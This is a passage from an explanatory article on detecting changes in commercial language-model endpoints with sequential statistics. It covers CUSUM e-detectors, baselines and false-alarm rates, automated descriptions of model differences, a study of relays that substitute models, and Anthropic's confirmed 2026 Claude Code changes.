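Even with valid e-values, a long quiet period makes the monitor slower to detect a change. The formula gives an e-value below 1 for every p-value above 0.25, so the tester's wealth usually shrinks while the model is unchanged. After 30 quiet days, wealth that started at 1 is typically about 0.003. A change that then gave a p-value of 0.01 every day would take six days to raise an alarm, instead of the two it would take at the start of monitoring.

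Control charts, which engineers developed to monitor production lines, avoid this delay. The best known is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a version for e-values:

$$M_t=e_t\times\max(M_{t-1},\,1)$$

Whenever the wealth drops below 1, the tester resets it to 1 before the next bet, so old losses don't delay the detection of a new change.

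Because the tester keeps adding money, a false alarm will happen eventually. The guarantee is therefore about the average number of checks before a false alarm, called the average run length, which is at least $1/\alpha$ when the threshold is $1/\alpha$. This bound comes from comparing CUSUM with a tester who stakes one new unit at every check and leaves all the bets running. After $t$ checks this tester has staked $t$ units, so if nothing has changed, the expected total wealth is at most $t$. Reaching a total of 1,000 therefore takes at least 1,000 checks on average. The CUSUM wealth equals that of the most successful of these bets, so it can't reach the threshold before the total does.

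In the earlier scheme, a threshold of 20 kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. Now it guarantees only that the monitor will run for an average of at least 20 checks before a false alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real changes slower to detect. The table shows this trade-off for a monitor that takes a fingerprint every hour and converts p-values with the formula above.

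| Threshold | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm | Fingerprints to detect a change, if each p-value is 0.01 | Fingerprints to detect a change, if each p-value is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 hours | 2 | 7 |
| 720 | 30 days | 5 | 15 |
| 8,760 | 1 year | 6 | 20 |

Reducing false alarms from one a month to one a year delays detection by only one fingerprint for the clearer change and five for the subtler one, because the evidence multiplies with each fingerprint.

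The average run length is the mean time between false alarms, but individual gaps can be much shorter or longer. The risk of a false alarm is roughly the same every hour, so a monitor with an average run length of one year still has about an 8% chance of a false alarm in any given month. A service that watched 189 endpoints with this setting could average one false alarm every two days.

If the tester knows the distributions both before and after the change, the CUSUM chart has the shortest worst-case detection delay of any method with the same average run length. Someone monitoring a commercial model rarely knows what the next change will look like, so using e-values from a general-purpose test will usually take longer to detect it than CUSUM would with both distributions known.

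### Resetting the baseline after an alarm

After a model's behaviour really changes, the old baseline is no longer useful for detecting the next change. Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that guarantees based on the old behaviour may then have to be suspended and rebuilt for the new behaviour.

After an alarm, Stability Monitor immediately uses the fingerprint that triggered it as the new baseline. If the alarm was false, that fingerprint probably helped cause it by being unusual. Ordinary fingerprints would then differ from the new baseline and could soon trigger a second false alarm. Collecting the new baseline from several later sessions is safer, although the monitor can't detect a further change in the meantime. If a provider moves users to a new model gradually, a baseline collected during the move would also contain outputs from both the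 old and new models.

With a threshold of 20 and valid e-values, the 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm applies separately to each period between resets, not to the monitor's whole run.

Testers should keep the old baseline when they set a new one. If the provider later repairs a fault that triggered an alarm, the repair will trigger a second alarm against the new baseline. Comparing the endpoint's outputs with the old baseline can then show whether it has returned to its earlier behaviour or changed to something else.

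### Slow drift

Some monitors update the baseline continuously, not just after an alarm. For example, Chauvin and colleagues' hourly log probability monitoring compares each day's responses with the previous day's. A moving baseline adapts to harmless variation, but it also adapts to slow changes, which the monitor can then miss.

Suppose a model's refusal rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, starting from 5%, and the tester collects 1,000 answers daily. The difference between two successive days is about a tenth of its standard error, so comparing each day with the day before would almost never detect the drift, however long it continued. After 30 days the rate would be 8%, and a comparison with the first day's answers would detect the difference nearly 80% of the time.

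Pooling all earlier fingerprints falls between these two approaches. If the endpoint drifts steadily, the pooled average moves half as fast, so the comparison shows only about half of the total change.

Sampling error in a fixed baseline affects every comparison with it, and those comparisons eventually flag changes that the tester has already accepted or that come from the date in the system prompt. Xie mentions research on systems of several AI agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn from their work.

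A tester can use both kinds of baseline, with a recent one for hourly or daily checks and the original one for monthly checks. The monthly checks add little to the cost, but they add to the overall chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds must account for them. For instance, the tester could limit each series to a 2.5% chance of ever raising a false alarm by raising its threshold from 20 to 40.

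## What does a statistically significant deviation show?

A tester who reports that "the model has changed" may be making any of four claims. Each needs its own evidence, and a small p-value supports only the first.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The outputs differ | A small p-value from a test with a known false-alarm rate |
| The difference is large | An estimate of the effect size with a confidence interval |
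| The difference matters for use or safety | Measurements of the behaviour that users depend on |
| The cause is known | An experiment that reproduces the deviation, or the provider's own records |

A p-value depends on both the sample size and the size of the difference. If a model refuses 5.0% of a million requests in March and 5.1% of a million in April, the p-value is about 0.001, although hardly any user would notice the change. A rise from 5% to 11% in samples of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.12, even though a real rise of that size would more than double the refusal rate.

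A clear difference may also be unimportant. The missing space in Zhu and colleagues' experiment made the Hamming test reject every time, and Fireworks failed Gao and colleagues' audit even though its accuracy was within a point of the baseline. Conversely, a change that barely affects a model's average behaviour can matter a great deal, for example if the model starts giving usable instructions for making a poison in one answer per 1,000.

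### How many alarms are false?

Even the first claim is often wrong, because most checks take place when nothing has changed. Suppose that 1% of a monitor's checks follow a real change, and that the test has 80% power and a significance level of 0.05. Out of 10,000 checks, the monitor can expect these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No change | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
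| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 alarms, 495 are false, or 86%. If a fraction $r$ of checks follow a real change, the general formula is

$$\text{false share of alarms}=\frac{(1-r)\,\alpha}{(1-r)\,\alpha+r\times\text{power}}$$

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on $r$. If half the resellers in an audit serve the wrong model, only 6% of the alarms are false. The share is much higher in routine monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues flagged 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a daily test with 80% power and a significance level of 0.05 would raise about 18 false alarms and 0.7 correct ones per endpoint each year, so 96% of alarms would be false. The true share may be lower, because Chauvin and colleagues' alarm rule ignored small shifts, which could be more common.

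The 86% is an average over strong and weak alarms. If the test statistic follows a bell curve, an alarm with a p-value of exactly 0.04 is false 97% of the time in this example, while one with a p-value of 0.0001 is false 16% of the time. Testers should therefore report the exact p-value, not just that it fell below 0.05.

### Following up an alarm

The easiest response to an alarm is to repeat the test on fresh samples. In the example, a second test would confirm 64 of the 80 correct alarms but only about 25 of the 495 false ones, reducing the share of false alarms from 86% to 28%. A third test would reduce it to about 2%. However, all three tests would detect only 51 of the original 100 changes, unless the tester collects larger samples for the repeats.

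This calculation assumes that the repeats are independent. If the first alarm came from an unlucky baseline, comparing new answers with the same baseline will probably raise the alarm again. A tester who may lose access to the old version of the model should therefore set aside part of the baseline in advance for use after an alarm. The repeat should also run in a different session. If the repeat shows no deviation, the first alarm may have been false, or the provider may already have fixed a short-lived fault.

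The next step is to estimate the size of the difference, again from data that did not trigger the alarm. Suppose 1,000 fresh answers from each version show refusal rates of 5% and 9%. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 6.2. That is good evidence of a rise, but a tester who can tolerate a rise of up to 3 points doesn't yet know whether the true rise exceeds that limit.

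A distance between embeddings or log probabilities has no direct meaning for users, so the tester also has to measure specific behaviours. A company that uses a model to write code might check how many programs pass their tests, whether the format is still right and how long the answers are. A safety team might check refusals of dangerous requests and refusals of harmless ones separately, because a change can raise both. The tester should list these behaviours before looking at the new answers and correct for the number of tests. If none of them has changed, the original deviation may still be real, since the model could differ in something that isn't on the list.

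To find the cause, the tester changes one thing at a time and keeps the rest fixed. Anthropic did this when it studied how computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks. It tried six resource limits with the same model, tasks and surrounding software. Tripling the strictest limit cut failures of the test infrastructure from 5.8% to 2.1% (p < 0.001), but success rates over the same range varied no more than chance would explain (p = 0.40).

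An outside tester can vary the system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, account and time of day, but not the provider's weights or GPUs. For an open-weight model, the tester can instead apply a suspected change, such as 8-bit quantisation, to a local copy and see whether it produces the same deviation. A match makes that explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because different causes can shift the outputs in similar ways. In Parikh's test of an endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5, for example, switching off reasoning made genuine copies resemble an older model.

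### Describing a change in plain language

It is hard to list the behaviours to test if nobody knows what has changed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have one language model propose differences in words and another check them on new outputs. Their method, published in May, needs only text from the two versions:

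1. The tester sends the same prompts to both versions and groups the prompts by topic.
2. For each group, the tester sets some prompts aside. GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each version to the remaining prompts and describes how the versions differ.
3. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, reads this description together with one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 has not seen. It doesn't know which version wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the first version. It does this for 80 to 400 answers per description, half from each version.
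4. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, checks whether answers from the first version tend to get higher ratings.
5. The tester applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the p-values and keeps the descriptions that pass.

The fresh answers are essential because a language model asked to compare two sets of 20 texts will usually find some difference, even if one model wrote both sets.

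The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those that the tester keeps. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{M}\,q$$

The tester then keeps the $i$ descriptions with the smallest p-values. Pope and colleagues set $q$ to 0.05. With 135 descriptions, a Bonferroni correction would keep only those with p-values below 0.00037. Benjamini–Hochberg would keep 40 descriptions if the 40th smallest p-value were at most 0.0148. Benjamini–Hochberg finds more real differences because it allows a few of the findings to be false.

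In a first trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received a hidden instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power. The trial covered 36 such personas, with four runs each, using prompts on 35 other subjects. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, and on average 65% of the subjects produced a correct description. The rate varied from 88% for a desire to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to. Another language model judged whether each description matched the persona. It agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 77% of the time.

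They then compared three altered Llama models with their originals. The first had been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The second was one in which they had rewritten ten facts directly in the weights. The third was one that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs.

| Alteration | Statements about personality and values | Openings of Wikipedia sentences | Questions about misconceptions |
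|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Ten rewritten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | fewer than 1 of 15 |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the tests used 120, 200 and 400 ratings per description respectively. This strengthens the result for the third model, which showed the fewest differences even though its test was the most sensitive.

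Some of the differences were unexpected. The model with ten rewritten facts kept straying to the subjects of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the rewritten facts was that a man had been living in Tirana, Albania's capital, when he died. A standard yes-or-no personality test found almost no change in this model. The model that had forgotten Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors, though the effect was mild.

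A description can pass without being entirely true, because it only has to help tell the two versions apart. GPT-5 often combined several differences in one sentence, and a single accurate one may be enough to pass. Pope and colleagues also had GPT-5 summarise the descriptions as broader themes, such as the model with rewritten facts being more willing to justify harm. They did not test these themes, so a safety team should treat such a theme as a reason to run a dedicated test. Someone comparing March with April would have to set aside whole sessions as well as prompts, because otherwise a description could pass by describing a quirk of one session.

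At about $0.09 per description, the method is too expensive for hourly monitoring but cheap enough to follow up an alarm.

### Several kinds of evidence about one endpoint

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of evidence to study "shadow APIs", relays that do not document where they send requests. The team, which is not the one that tested IRIS, found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, it tested eight models at three of the services, or 24 endpoints in all.

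They compared each endpoint with the official one in four ways. They used LLMmap, the identification tool by Pasquini and colleagues, to find the closest known model, and Gao and colleagues' test to check whether the outputs came from the same distribution. They also measured accuracy on benchmarks and used response times to assess how steadily the service ran.

LLMmap identified a model other than the one claimed at 11 of the 24 endpoints. At three more, it identified the claimed model, but the match was unusually distant. Gao and colleagues' test found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about three. In a controlled trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. The honest endpoints in this trial served the claimed model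 without alterations, so these rates may not apply to relays that change the system prompt or other settings.

Many of the 24 endpoints clearly behaved differently from the official ones. It is much less clear which model each of them was serving, as three cases illustrate:

| Endpoints | Closest model by LLMmap | Equality test on mathematics and science | Accuracy compared with the official endpoint |
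|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at services A and E | GLM-4-9B | Rejected on both | 2 to 8 points lower in mathematics |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner at A | DeepSeek-Chat | Rejected on both | 39 points lower in mathematics |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash at E | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rejected on neither | About 47 points lower in medicine |

GLM-4-9B is a small open-weight model. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved 3% of the same mathematics problems, so GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have come within 8 points of GPT-5. LLMmap always returns the closest model on its list, and the match here was much more distant than the official GPT-5's match to its own fingerprint. The endpoints probably did differ from the official one, but it is doubtful that they ran GLM-4-9B. In four of the 11 mismatches, LLMmap returned a larger or newer model from the same family, which a relay would have no obvious financial reason to substitute.

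The DeepSeek results are more coherent, because an endpoint that skipped the reasoning step would resemble DeepSeek-Chat, fail the equality test and do badly at mathematics.

The Gemini case is the most troubling for fingerprinting because all three services matched the right model, yet accuracy on US medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37% at each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services cut back the model's reasoning to save money. A tester could check this by switching off reasoning at the official endpoint and asking the same questions. If accuracy stayed well above 37%, something else must be responsible, perhaps software the services share.

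Zhang and colleagues rated an endpoint as high risk if at least three of the four kinds of evidence counted against it, and 11 endpoints met that threshold. They call the four kinds of evidence independent, but one cause can affect several of them. Missing reasoning, for example, could change the fingerprint, the distribution, the accuracy and the response times. Three adverse results therefore make it very likely that the endpoint behaves differently, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence that the model was substituted.

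A statistical analysis found no link between a mismatched identity and a loss of accuracy; the estimated effect was 0.2 percentage points. With only 24 endpoints, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +15 points, so the data can't rule out a large effect. Without the three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints, the estimate rises to 7.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model and its outputs match another, but they add that this doesn't establish the operator's intent. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that an endpoint is genuine, and a provider that can recognise test queries can make a test uninformative.

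### Changes that providers confirmed in 2026

Confirmed changes are valuable because they allow a comparison between what outsiders inferred and what actually happened. The most detailed case of 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. By April, users had complained for weeks that it had got worse. According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* then traced the complaints to three changes:

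- **Less reasoning by default.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long delays could make the program appear frozen. It told users in a message inside the program, and reversed the change on 7 April.
- **Lost reasoning.** From 26 March, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
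- **Shorter answers.** On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Outsiders were right that the tool's behaviour had changed, but they had more trouble finding the cause. An analysis from AMD attributed the change to a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting online as bcherny, replied that this setting affected only the display. Anthropic later confirmed that two other changes had reduced or deleted reasoning, so the analysis was right that reasoning was involved but wrong about the mechanism. Anthropic had earlier denied altering the model to free up computing power, which was consistent with its later finding of three other causes.

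According to Anthropic, the model's own endpoint was unaffected. A fingerprint taken there with fixed settings would have correctly shown no change, but it would not have tested Claude Code. To do that, a tester would have had to run probes through Claude Code itself. Detecting the lost reasoning would also have required sessions with a pause of more than an hour.

Anthropic's own tests initially failed to reproduce the problems, and the instruction about shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Such a drop is easy to miss. For example, detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 57% with 80% power would take about 4,200 independent answers from each version. Anthropic also says that the instruction caused harm in combination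 with other changes to the prompt. Testing changes one at a time can miss harm that occurs only when they are combined.

The other public evidence from 2026 is more limited. In one case, Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to detect that Together AI had replaced a Mistral model. On 27 October, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported a "potential issue" with three of its services. In its first minutes, the notice gave no cause and didn't specify whether the problem affected the quality of answers or only their speed. If an outside test had flagged a change that day, the notice would have given the result some support but wouldn't have confirmed the cause.

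### Should providers disclose every change?

Chauvin and colleagues want providers to disclose every systematic change, because any of them can affect the reproducibility of research. A provider also can't know what each customer depends on; the instruction about shorter answers, for example, looked harmless to the company that wrote it.

The alternative is to require disclosure only when a change exceeds a tolerance. Some providers, such as Nebius, make changes so often that customers notified of every one might ignore even the important notices. Together AI's redirect policy already makes this kind of distinction. Anthropic's new rules also depend on a change's expected effect, since they require gradual releases and broader testing for changes that could make Claude less capable.

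It is hard to decide who should set the tolerance and for which behaviour. In Richter and colleagues' translation test, a tolerance based on adding examples to the prompt was wide enough to hide the replacement of the entire model. For researchers who use relays, Zhang and colleagues recommend a protocol that allows a fingerprint to be up to 1.25 times as far from its reference as the official endpoint is, but also rejects an endpoint after any significant result in an equality test. With enough samples, the equality test would reject even tiny differences, so the tolerance would have no effect.

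Providers could resolve part of the disagreement by keeping a public log. A provider knows when it has changed the weights, the numerical precision, the system prompt or the default settings, so it can log every such change without a statistical test. It could send notices only about changes that exceed a published tolerance. Researchers who got an unexpected result could then check the log for changes around that date, and other customers would not be notified every time the provider used a new GPU.

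A log cannot include changes that the provider doesn't know about. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. Bugs such as the one that deleted Claude's reasoning would also be missing from the log until someone found them, so outside tests would be useful even if every provider disclosed everything it knew.
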